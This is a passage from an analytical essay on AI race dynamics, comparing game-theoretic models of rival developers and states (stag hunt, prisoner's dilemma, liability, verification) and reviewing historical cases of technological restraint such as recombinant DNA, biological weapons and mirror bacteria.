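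A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by 1/µ times that amount, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when:

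s × e/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(e × n)

(If this comes to more than 1, the team is completely safe.) Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to be the one whose precautions matter, and so takes fewer precautions.

The formulas for all three levels of information that Armstrong and colleagues consider give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
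|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, development is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e. When the top two are almost level, the winner takes hardly any precautions. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak.

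Adding teams occasionally reduces the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters far more than corner-cutting, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. When µ is 10 and e is 1, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%.

### When the cost of catastrophe cancels out

Every team in that model builds as fast as its chosen precautions allow, so it chooses only how careful to be. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) asks when a rival would deploy at all. Tan models preemption, which means acting early so that a rival doesn't act first.

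Let V be the prize for deploying first, I the cost of deploying, D the cost of a catastrophe to each rival, and p the conditional risk. In the simplest case, the leader takes the whole prize and the follower gets nothing. A catastrophe hits both of them, whoever caused it. Their expected payoffs are:

leader: (1 − p)V − pD − I

follower: −pD

Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage of leading:

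(1 − p)V − I

A developer that expects its rival to deploy faces the same expected loss from catastrophe whether it leads or follows, so it may as well try for the prize. It should want to go first whenever V is above I/(1 − p), however large D, the harm from a catastrophe, would be.

Suppose the prize is 100, deployment costs 10, a catastrophe costs each side 1,000, and the conditional risk is 20%. Then:

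leader: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130

follower: −0.2 × 1,000 = −200

Both outcomes are bad, but leading is better than following by 70, so each rival tries to deploy first. If the catastrophe caused a loss of 2,000 instead, the leader would get −330 and the follower −400, which is still a difference of 70.

A developer with no rival would behave very differently, because it could choose not to deploy and avoid the danger altogether. So would a planner who counted both rivals' losses:

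| Who decides | Smallest prize that justifies deploying if D is 1,000 | If D is 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A developer that expects its rival to deploy | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| A developer with no rival | 262.5 | 512.5 |
| A planner who counts both sides' losses | 512.5 | 1,012.5 |

Tan calls the gap between the first two rows the "suicide region". For any prize in that range, rivals deploy at an expected loss. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger because it raises the prize a lone developer would require but doesn't change the rivals' threshold.

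Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive as long as the other side doesn't strike either, so making nuclear war more destructive makes a first strike less attractive. Tan assumes that waiting protects nobody in the AI race.

The conditional risk p affects the rivals' decision only if it is very high. With a prize of 100, leading is better than following until p reaches 90%. Below that, p affects how much the rivals expect to lose but not what they do.

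In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a worse catastrophe makes teams more careful. They measure enmity (e) relative to disaster, so the worse a disaster would be, the less a rival's victory matters. If winning is worth 100, losing 0 and disaster −1,000, e is 100/1,100, or 0.09. With five teams who know nobody's capability and a µ of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 34%. If the disaster is twice as bad, the teams take full precautions and the chance falls to zero. Those teams control how safe their own AI will be, whereas Tan's rivals can improve safety only by waiting, and each thinks the other won't wait.

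### Believing oneself the safer developer

The cancellation is exact only if both rivals would be equally safe. Suppose a developer puts its own risk at 20% and its rival's at 30%. It now expects to lose 300 by following and still expects to lose 130 by leading, so the advantage of going first grows from 70 to 170. If the loss from a catastrophe were 2,000 instead of 1,000, the advantage would be 270, so a worse catastrophe gives the developer more reason to hurry.

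Tan calls the extra incentive the "saviour premium". It equals D times the difference between the two risks, so the people most worried about catastrophe feel it most strongly, as long as they trust themselves more than they trust their rivals. Two rivals can both feel it, although at least one must be wrong about who is safer. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

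The same term can also favor standing aside. If the developer thinks its rival's risk is only 10%, it expects to lose 100 by following and 130 by leading, so it should let the rival win. A difference in risk of seven percentage points is enough to cancel the 70-point advantage. Dropping out can also be better if it gives the rival time to be careful, as it would in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a longer lead makes the winner safer. If dropping out cut the risk from 20% to 12%, the follower would expect to lose 120, which is better than losing 130 by winning a hurried race. Tan's central result is therefore fragile, because it needs rivals who think the chance of catastrophe is the same whoever wins.

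### More firms, less safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide limited resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but slows the firm down. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

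They also find a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which they race even though achieving it has a negative expected value. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Tan's model uses the same reasoning, but here it applies only when the market is large enough.

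The critical size also determines whether extra resources make AGI safer. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. In a market below the critical size, they also make it safer, because firms can spend more on both speed and safety, but in a market above that size they make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe if only a few firms are racing.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues agree with Armstrong and colleagues that having fewer competitors usually makes the race safer. Neither model includes the usual costs of monopoly or the danger of leaving such a powerful technology in very few hands.

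### If the rival would hold back

Tan's comparison is between leading and following, so in both cases somebody deploys. It leaves out the case in which nobody does. If neither rival deploys, each gets 0, since there is no prize, no cost and no catastrophe. One rival's payoffs in the worked example are then:

| | The other refrains | The other deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | 0 | −200 |
| **Deploy** | −130 | −165 |

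(If both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first, so each expects the average of −130 and −200.)

As Tan says, a developer that expects the other to deploy should deploy too, because −165 is better than −200. But a developer that expects the other to refrain should also refrain, because 0 is better than −130. Both deploying and both refraining are therefore stable outcomes, since in either case neither developer gains by switching alone.

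Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if they can rely on the other. A prisoner's dilemma is harsher because each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. The only stable outcome is that both defect, even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, by someone who teaches philosophy, argues that people wrongly describe the AI race as the harsher game. Its model ignores the cost of deployment. If winning is worth W and doom costs D, building alone is worse than mutual restraint when the chance of doom is above:

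W/(W + D)

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, this comes to 10%. A low enough risk does produce a prisoner's dilemma, and in the worked example there are four ranges:

| Conditional risk | If the other refrains | If the other deploys | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4.3% | Deploy | Deploy | Both prefer a race to mutual restraint |
| 4.3% to 8.2% | Deploy | Deploy | Prisoner's dilemma |
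| 8.2% to 90% | Refrain | Deploy | Stag hunt |
| Above 90% | Refrain | Refrain | Neither deploys |

The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that the threat of destruction can't prevent a race to AGI the way it prevents nuclear war. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but people who fear AGI see building it as equivalent to firing a weapon. A country that held back would have no way to retaliate if its rival built a safe AGI in secret. Ash concluded that deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom were well above 50%.

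Retaliation isn't needed in a stag hunt, though, because the danger of its own system is enough to deter each side. Ash's figure of 50% is right only if the loss from catastrophe is no larger than the gain from winning. If the prize in the worked example were 1,000, the same size as the catastrophe, the stag hunt would begin at a risk of about 50% instead of 8%.

Much depends on how highly the people who decide value winning. One commenter on the essay pointed out that an ageing leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying soon and living almost forever. Someone who accepts the longest life expectancies in Bostrom's calculations could think even a large risk of doom is worth taking, whatever their rivals do. The essayist doubted that government officials think this way but thought company bosses might.

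Restraint also becomes easier if we drop the essay's assumption that only the first superintelligence matters. If a misaligned system built by the loser of a race could also cause doom, joining the race would add to the danger. A side might then do better to refrain even if it expected its rival to build.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, also find that either game is possible. They assume that one of two countries will certainly develop AGI, so restraint means developing it at a normal pace instead of an accelerated one. Let A be the payoff for being first, B the payoff for being second, and c the cost of the extra danger, which both countries bear if either accelerates. If one accelerates and the other doesn't, the slower one has a chance x of still being first. Accelerating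 alone therefore gains a country:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

If the expected gain from acceleration exceeds the shared cost, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, but if the cost is higher, they can both hold back. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%, the expected gain is 0.25 × (100 − 20), or 20, so mutual restraint is stable when the shared cost is above 20.

Restraint can survive a smaller cost if the countries make the choice again and again. Suppose they agree that if one of them ever accelerates, both will do so from then on. A country that breaks the agreement gets a head start for only one round, but both will bear the extra danger when AGI arrives. If ordinary progress pays equally well at either speed, restraint is stable when:

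c > (chance that AGI arrives in this round) × (0.5 − x)(A − B)

With a shared loss of 10 and the same gain of 20, the countries can hold back as long as the chance that AGI arrives in the current round is below 50%. Restraint matters most as AGI gets closer, but it also becomes harder to sustain, because a head start is more likely to decide the race and the threat of future retaliation deters less.

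*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It mainly argues that supporters of racing underestimate the danger and overestimate what the winner would gain, since it is doubtful that the winner could completely dominate the losers. It also argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. That doesn't apply if the rival will race regardless, but it matters a great deal in a stag hunt, where the rival's choice depends on what it expects the other side to do.

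The objection about the size of the prize affects Tan's calculation too. If the follower would get 30% of the benefits instead of nothing, the advantage of leading in the worked example would fall from 70 to 22.

Tan replies that RAND's model describes the situation before a race begins, when each side can still choose whether to start. Once the race is under way, Tan argues, a developer should assume that its rival will keep accelerating. Tan thus concedes that mutual restraint would be stable if rivals could reach it. Rivals have the same reasons to stop or continue in both models, but the models differ in what each rival should expect the other to do.

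### How much trust does restraint need?

Let b be the chance that the other side deploys. In the worked example, refraining costs 200b on average. Deploying costs 130 if the other refrains and 165 if it doesn't, which averages 130 + 35b. Refraining is better when:

200b < 130 + 35b, or b < 79%

So a developer should hold back even if it thinks the other will probably deploy. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 2,000, the limit rises to 90%. Severity therefore matters, because a worse catastrophe makes restraint worth the risk at lower levels of trust. Tan's result is the special case in which b is 100%.

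But this assumes that losing the race costs nothing beyond the missed prize. A government might fear that the winner would conquer it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, suppose that states care above all about survival and regard being at an enemy's mercy as no better than human extinction. If losing the race costs 1,000 in the worked example, the same as a catastrophe, the limit drops sharply:

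| Situation | Refrain if the chance that the other deploys is below |
|---|---|
| Worked example | 79% |
| Catastrophe costs twice as much | 90% |
| Losing the race is as bad as catastrophe | 23% |

The essay is right that the fear of losing can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But the fear can make restraint require so much trust that the difference between the two games matters little in practice.

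In Katzke and Futerman's example of how a state might reason, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, which would mean either a loss of control or Chinese domination. The United States builds it because the second risk is larger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

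Even so, Katzke and Futerman think cooperation is possible, because a race would have other dangers. A state that expected to lose might attack its rival's data centres before the rival finished its project. Even a state that won and kept control might give a few officials or executives so much power that its democracy didn't survive. These dangers make building alone less valuable, and so make it easier to refrain. If both states recognise the dangers, each also has reason to doubt that the other would race to the end.

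Rivals find it harder to trust each other when there are more of them. If each of five others has a 90% chance of holding back, and they decide independently, there is still a 41% chance that at least one deploys the technology.

### Finding out whether a rival has stopped

In a stag hunt, neither side gains by breaking away from mutual restraint, so an agreement can hold without punishments as long as each side knows that the other is keeping it. Abraham and colleagues therefore want ways for the United States and China to share information and check each other's commitments.

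Armstrong and colleagues' finding that more information makes races more dangerous concerns a different kind of information. The teams in their model are committed to racing and learn how close the race is. Inspectors checking an agreement would try to show whether anyone is racing at all. In practice, it may be hard to show that without also revealing how close the race is, because an inspector who sees how a rival uses its computers will probably learn how advanced its AI is.

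Tan thinks monitoring would help early on and could do harm later. A leader that knew its rival was years behind could take its time and make the technology safer. But near the end, a country that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush to deploy an unsafe system first.

Rivals may also struggle to agree to stop because inspections could expose their secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because inspections must reveal enough to prove that a country is complying, but not enough to threaten its security. Inspections work best when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and is kept apart from the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general meets neither condition, but they think a superintelligence project would meet both, since it would need the very largest data centres. This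 is less convincing if companies reach superintelligence by gradually improving the general-purpose systems they already sell. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that control would be harder if developers could train such a system with much less computing power, or spread the work over many sites.

The speed of detection matters too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. The danger lasts until both have stopped, after which they keep the profits from what they have built. When the danger is high enough, each firm would like to stop if and only if the other does. Similarly, in January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favor a pause if all their competitors paused too.

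If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and knows that the other is rational, the race ends at or before that level of danger, because whoever stops first can be confident that the other will follow. If detection is slow, a firm that stops loses ground to a rival that hasn't noticed, while the danger continues. If it is slow enough, both may keep racing until a disaster happens.

Doubt about whether the other firm would ever stop makes the effect of detection much less predictable. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would stop. If the model's unit of time is a year, the outcome depends on the average delay before a firm learns that the other has stopped:

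| Average delay | What happens |
|---|---|
| More than about 28 months | Both may stop together on an agreed date, or both may race |
| About 7 to 28 months | Both always race |
| Less than about 7 months | Stopping first can pay, and two firms that would both stop may well do so |

If firms are slow to detect whether a rival has stopped, a firm that keeps racing until it has proof runs a high risk of disaster, so it does better to stop on the agreed date. Somewhat faster detection makes waiting for proof less dangerous, so each firm prefers to let the other stop first, and the agreement collapses. When detection is faster still, a firm can risk stopping first because a willing rival will soon notice and follow.

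Such a low level of trust can be enough in this example because the danger is extreme, with a race ending in disaster after about a year on average. The exact delays shouldn't guide policy, but the example is a useful warning that a modest improvement in monitoring could make an agreement less stable, especially between rivals who barely trust each other.

### Making it less attractive to go first

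Verification does not change the payoffs. Tan proposes two ways to change them so that developers would have less reason to go first, even if they expected a rival to deploy.

One is private liability, which doesn't cancel because only the developer that deploys pays it. Tan calculates that a liability of 2D, or 2,000 in the worked example, would make rivals wait for as large a prize as a planner would. A smaller liability would stop this particular deployment. The leader's advantage is 70, so if the leader pays only when a catastrophe happens, which has a probability of 20%, a liability of 350 removes the advantage.

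Nobody could collect the money after everyone was dead, so Tan suggests that developers deposit it in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Because the loss would be certain, the deposit would be a stronger deterrent than the calculation implies. In the worked example, a deposit of 70 would deter as much as a liability of 350.

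As Tan admits, no company could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe. A developer might also willingly give up its deposit if deploying first brought overwhelming power. Liability is still a reasonable way to restrain companies in a single country, where a government can demand the deposit before they deploy, but no authority could demand one from the governments of the United States and China.

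The other proposal is to share the prize, for example through a "windfall clause" in which developers promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. If the follower gets a share S, the advantage of leading becomes:

(1 − 2S)(1 − p)V − I

The advantage in the worked example disappears when the share, S, is 44%, but S would have to be 49% to match the planner's threshold. Sharing equally would go too far, because each rival would want the other to pay the cost of deploying, even if the technology were perfectly safe. Tan thinks it is worth erring towards sharing too much, since a delay does much less harm than a catastrophe.

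A company can make an enforceable promise to share its profits, but a state that had won overwhelming power could break such a promise, and its rival would know this beforehand. Such promises therefore work best when the winner's power would be limited, which is when the race is already less intense.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about voluntary commitments, at least between companies. If one firm can convincingly promise to invest more in safety and move more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. A cautious government project could have a similar effect. In their model, companies also have a selfish reason to support regulation, because rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to give up safety for speed. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs for states that believe their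 survival is at stake, so they put their hopes in verification instead.

### Agreeing that the danger is real

Mutual restraint can also fail because one side isn't worried enough. Suppose one developer puts the conditional risk at 20% and its rival puts it at 5%. By its own estimate, the rival gains from deploying alone:

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 − 10 = +35

The rival will therefore deploy regardless of what the worried developer does. The worried developer can predict this, and it races too because it prefers −165 to −200. A single optimist is enough to start a race that the other side believes is disastrous, and better verification would only confirm that the optimist was racing.

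Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and the same view of the danger, and they conclude that cooperation depends on both judging that the risks outweigh the advantage of being first. Forecasters disagree widely, so governments may not agree on this soon. Persuading the less worried side would do more to encourage restraint than further alarming the side that is already convinced.

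Some people hope that a limited disaster will provide this evidence. Tan expects such a "warning shot" to change little, because it would only raise people's estimate of how much harm a catastrophe would do, and that quantity cancels out. In a stag hunt, however, an accident that raised the optimist's estimate from 5% to 20% would turn an expected gain of 35 into a loss of 130, making restraint possible. But if each side took the accident as proof that the other was careless, both would have a stronger reason to deploy first.

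## Has known danger ever stopped a technology?

In a stag hunt, each rival holds back only if it thinks the others might do the same. Someone who believes that nobody can stop a technology therefore has little reason to hold back, so the belief can be partly self-fulfilling. The historians Hecht and Allen, quoted in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, similarly point out that the belief has consequences when influential people hold it.

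People have held back from dangerous technologies many times, but mostly for a limited period or when they had little to gain by going ahead.

### The case for inevitability

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic, whatever people decide. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, offered a cautious version called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that as long as scientific and technological development doesn't effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide. On this view, neglecting a line of research only delays the result, because better instruments and wider knowledge will eventually make the work achievable with very little effort.

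Bostrom didn't insist that this was strictly true. It would be false if some possible technology were too hard to ever develop, or if people could develop one but never did.

The conjecture also leaves a lot of room for choice. It sets no deadline, so a ban that held for three centuries wouldn't contradict it. Bostrom also noted that people who obtain a capability don't have to use it. The chance of proceeding (P) covers deployment as well as development, so P could be low even if the conjecture were true.

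In a February 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe, who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, said restraint might not last because of competition between societies. A society can ignore a new technology until another uses it to become richer or stronger. The first must then adopt it too or risk losing its resources to the other. Dafoe thinks historians who study individual decisions can easily miss this pressure, because wars are rare and people often adopt a technology before anyone has threatened them.

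Dafoe's main example is Japan. Early in the Tokugawa period, which began in 1603, the country's rulers gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. Japan held to this policy for roughly 200 years, though guns never disappeared, since farmers kept many to protect their crops. In 1853, Commodore Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and Japan set about learning everything it could from Western industry.

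The legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists the same policy as an example of successful restraint in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Both readings are reasonable, since the policy lasted two centuries but Japan could keep it only while stronger countries left it alone.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, go much further than Bostrom. They expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses. Inventors often reach the same idea independently. On 14 February 1876, for example, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Isolated civilisations also developed many of the same technologies, including writing and metalworking.

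This is good evidence that one inventor will achieve little by refusing to build something. It's weaker evidence about what happens when everyone able to build it has a reason not to, because neither Bell nor Gray thought the telephone might kill them.

Barnett and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, who co-founded another AI company, argues that people who thought full automation was inevitable wouldn't need to recruit anyone to bring it about.

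### Does the theory allow any exceptions?

Barnett and colleagues accept that some countries have nearly given up nuclear power, but they think this was easy because those countries could use coal and gas instead. They call human cloning a genuine counterexample, though not an important one, since it would take decades or centuries to give a country any real advantage. They therefore narrow their initial claim, concluding that people can delay but not forgo a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

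Drago objects that nothing could disprove this. If people develop a technology, a determinist can say its advantages were decisive, and if they don't, that the advantages were too small. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used carts, even though carts would have been useful. A determinist can answer that wheels are common in Mexico now, but then the theory predicts only that useful things spread eventually. In the later essay *No True Scotland*, Maas makes a similar complaint about people who dismiss every counterexample from before the industrial revolution by saying the society wasn't truly technological.

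We can test the narrower claim if we judge the advantages before looking at the outcome. Barnett and colleagues propose nuclear weapons as the true test, because nothing else can replace them. Maas's *Paths Untaken* counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today. That is far more restraint than the theory predicts, although many of the states that gave up their programmes had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them.

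But several countries did build the bomb. Each abandoned programme makes nuclear war somewhat less likely, since one fewer country can start it. If a single project could cause human extinction, abandoning thirty projects would do little to reduce the risk as long as one continued.

### Danger, cost and disgust

Examples of restraint are easy to find if neglected technologies count. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that economic pressure is weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, while bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. If such a valuable drug could wait eleven years without anyone holding it back, a deliberate effort to slow a technology may not need to be very strong.

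Grace also lists technologies that people seem to have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and much medical research. Maas has gathered about 160 possible cases of delay or abandonment, many of which still need proper investigation.

Danger was only one of the reasons that technologies were delayed or abandoned. People in England held off building sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned the machines. Soviet officials dropped plans for an early computer network after bureaucratic infighting. The United States gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft partly because of the risk and partly because of the cost. Maas also mentions the view that early electric cars lost out because drivers thought petrol cars were more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel much further.

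AI Impacts, a research group, uses a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project looks for cases in which someone could have gained substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm that wouldn't directly affect them. This excludes machines that were merely expensive or useless. It also excludes self-preservation, which could matter a great deal with AI because a developer who expected to die in the catastrophe would have a selfish reason to stop. Grace thinks a system its makers expected to destroy the world would be no more tempting to build than a machine nobody wants, but this is true only if the makers believe in the danger.

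### Five decisions

American and British scientists began work on the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that the German project was far from success. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left Los Alamos. He is the only scientist known to have quit the project for reasons of conscience. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested the first bomb ten weeks later.

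In 1942 some Manhattan Project scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they went ahead after calculations persuaded them that it wouldn't. In June 1945 a group of them in Chicago warned that a surprise attack on Japan would lead to an arms race. But the government had already spent most of $2 billion and was still at war.

The United States started the Manhattan Project because it feared a German bomb, but continued after that threat was gone. No other country was close to having a bomb, so the United States could have stopped without losing a race. Rotblat recalled that General Groves, who ran the project, had said in 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

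President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and an international treaty banning them took effect in 1975. American advisers thought that these weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and that developing them would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction, so the United States had little reason to keep them.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too until he visited their former weapons sites in 1991. Better inspections might have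 exposed the Soviet programme and also reassured the Soviets that the Americans were complying.

**Recombinant DNA.** In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some feared that bacteria carrying new genes might escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments, and nobody is known to have broken the pause.

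About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. A few experiments remained off limits. The US government issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years as the fears faded. By 1978 scientists had used the technique to make human insulin.

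The scientists gave up very little by waiting. They expected to be able to resume their work later, their competitors were waiting too, and most depended on public grants and on journals that could refuse to publish their results.

**Cloned and gene-edited babies.** The birth of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997, suggested that humans might be cloned too. Dozens of countries banned human cloning, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Grace finds this striking because countries held back with little explicit coordination, even though some forms of human genetic engineering might have made them more competitive.

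Restraint on editing the genes of embryos has been less complete. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited embryos to make children resistant to HIV. Three babies were born, and a Chinese court sent He to prison for three years. By 2025 at least two American start-ups were openly working towards editing embryos.

Danger to the child was a major reason for holding back from human cloning and embryo editing, but so was moral revulsion. Demand was also low. Few people wanted a clone, and couples who carry a genetic disease can usually avoid passing it on by screening embryos, which leaves little medical need for editing them.

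**Mirror bacteria.** Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism and that it could spread through people, animals and plants with few natural enemies. The scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells themselves, recommended that nobody create one.

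They thought building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which research to restrict. Some chemists worried that broad limits would stop useful work on mirror molecules, which might make longer-lasting drugs, but chemists can make many of these molecules without mirror bacteria. Nobody is known to have made a mirror bacterium by late 2026, but two years without one is weak evidence that restraint works, because the work was expected to take at least ten years anyway.

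### Why some restraint lasted

| Technology | Who saw the danger | What going ahead offered | Could others check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Scientists on the project | Victory and military supremacy | Hardly at all | The United States built and used it |
| Biological weapons | Scientists and governments | Little to the United States; more in Soviet eyes | No routine inspections | The United States stopped; the Soviet Union cheated |
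| Recombinant DNA | The researchers themselves | Important discoveries, and later large profits | Informally, through funders and journals | Work paused for seven months |
| Cloned or edited babies | Scientists, governments and the public | Little that other methods couldn't provide | Partly | No confirmed clones; three edited children |
| Mirror bacteria | Researchers, including some in the field | Little so far | Partly, while few laboratories have the skills | Nobody is known to have made one |

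These outcomes depended more on what people stood to gain than on how well they could monitor one another. The recombinant DNA pause held even though nobody inspected laboratories. Verification mattered most for biological weapons, where one government still wanted the weapons it had promised to give up.

Recombinant DNA research was also easier to stop because the biologists who feared it were the people who would have done the experiments, so they only had to agree among themselves. The scientists who worried about the atomic bomb worked for a government that could carry on without them, as it did after Rotblat left.

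Five cases are too few to separate these causes properly. The people in charge most readily accepted that a technology was dangerous when it offered the least, perhaps because they had so little to lose by accepting it. In none of the five cases did determined rivals permanently give up something they all thought extremely valuable. The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes come closest, but those states gave up a weapon that others kept.

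*Paths Untaken* identifies several features that helped stop technologies in the past: a long development path with no profitable products along the way, a single institution in control, and public aversion. Mirror bacteria have the first feature for now. Maas thought in 2022 that all three were weak or absent in AI. Companies can sell each improved AI system, so stopping means giving up existing income. Maas still concludes that states and scientists have shown more restraint than one would expect from their narrow interests.

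### How much is a delay worth?

Most successful restraint has been a delay, or may yet turn out to be one. Barnett and colleagues are right that one generation without human cloning doesn't show that people will forgo it for ever. A rough calculation supports them. If we begin with no idea how likely a ban is to fail each year, and it has held for n years, the chance that it holds for another m is:

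(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Statisticians call this Laplace's rule of succession. Dolly's birth was announced nearly 30 years ago, so the chance of another 30 years without a human clone is 31/61, or about 51%, and the chance of another 300 years is about 9%. Even these figures may be too high, because the rule assumes that the temptation stays the same, and cloning is getting easier. In 2018 scientists in China announced the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly.

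An even chance of another 30 years' delay is still worth having if people use the time well. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of causing extinction, and safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. Thirty years of delay would cut the risk to about 4%, even if people were certain to build the technology eventually. The biologists at Asilomar used their much shorter pause to work out how to contain the experiments.

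Delaying a technology can also lead to many deaths. According to Grace, US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows how many people a vaccine would have saved, since an effective one might have taken decades to develop anyway. But if it had prevented even 1% of the deaths for ten years, it would have saved 50,000 people.

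### The cases that nobody remembers

We can't work out how often restraint succeeds by counting famous examples. The hydrogen bomb is famous, but few people know that the physicist Edward Teller also proposed a weapon, never built, that would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Maas argues that people therefore underestimate how common restraint has been. They may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even though the people who abandoned it thought it might.

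Other biases make restraint look easier than it is. Researchers looking for examples of restraint will find many cases where the temptation was small, and these tell us little about whether people would resist a large one. Failures can also stay hidden. A list of successes drawn up in 1978 would probably have included the ban on biological weapons, because the Soviet programme was still secret.

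## What have AI companies and governments done when safety and speed conflict?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held back AI models that worried them, although they were in a race and no law required it. The delays they announced lasted weeks or months. Both companies had largely ignored earlier requests from outsiders to stop, and Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to stop even if others did not.

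### Requests to stop

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a charity, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed its open letter, including Elon Musk. No leading company announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and Musk unveiled his own AI company, xAI, in July. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 yet, but the letter probably wasn't the reason, because he also criticised it.

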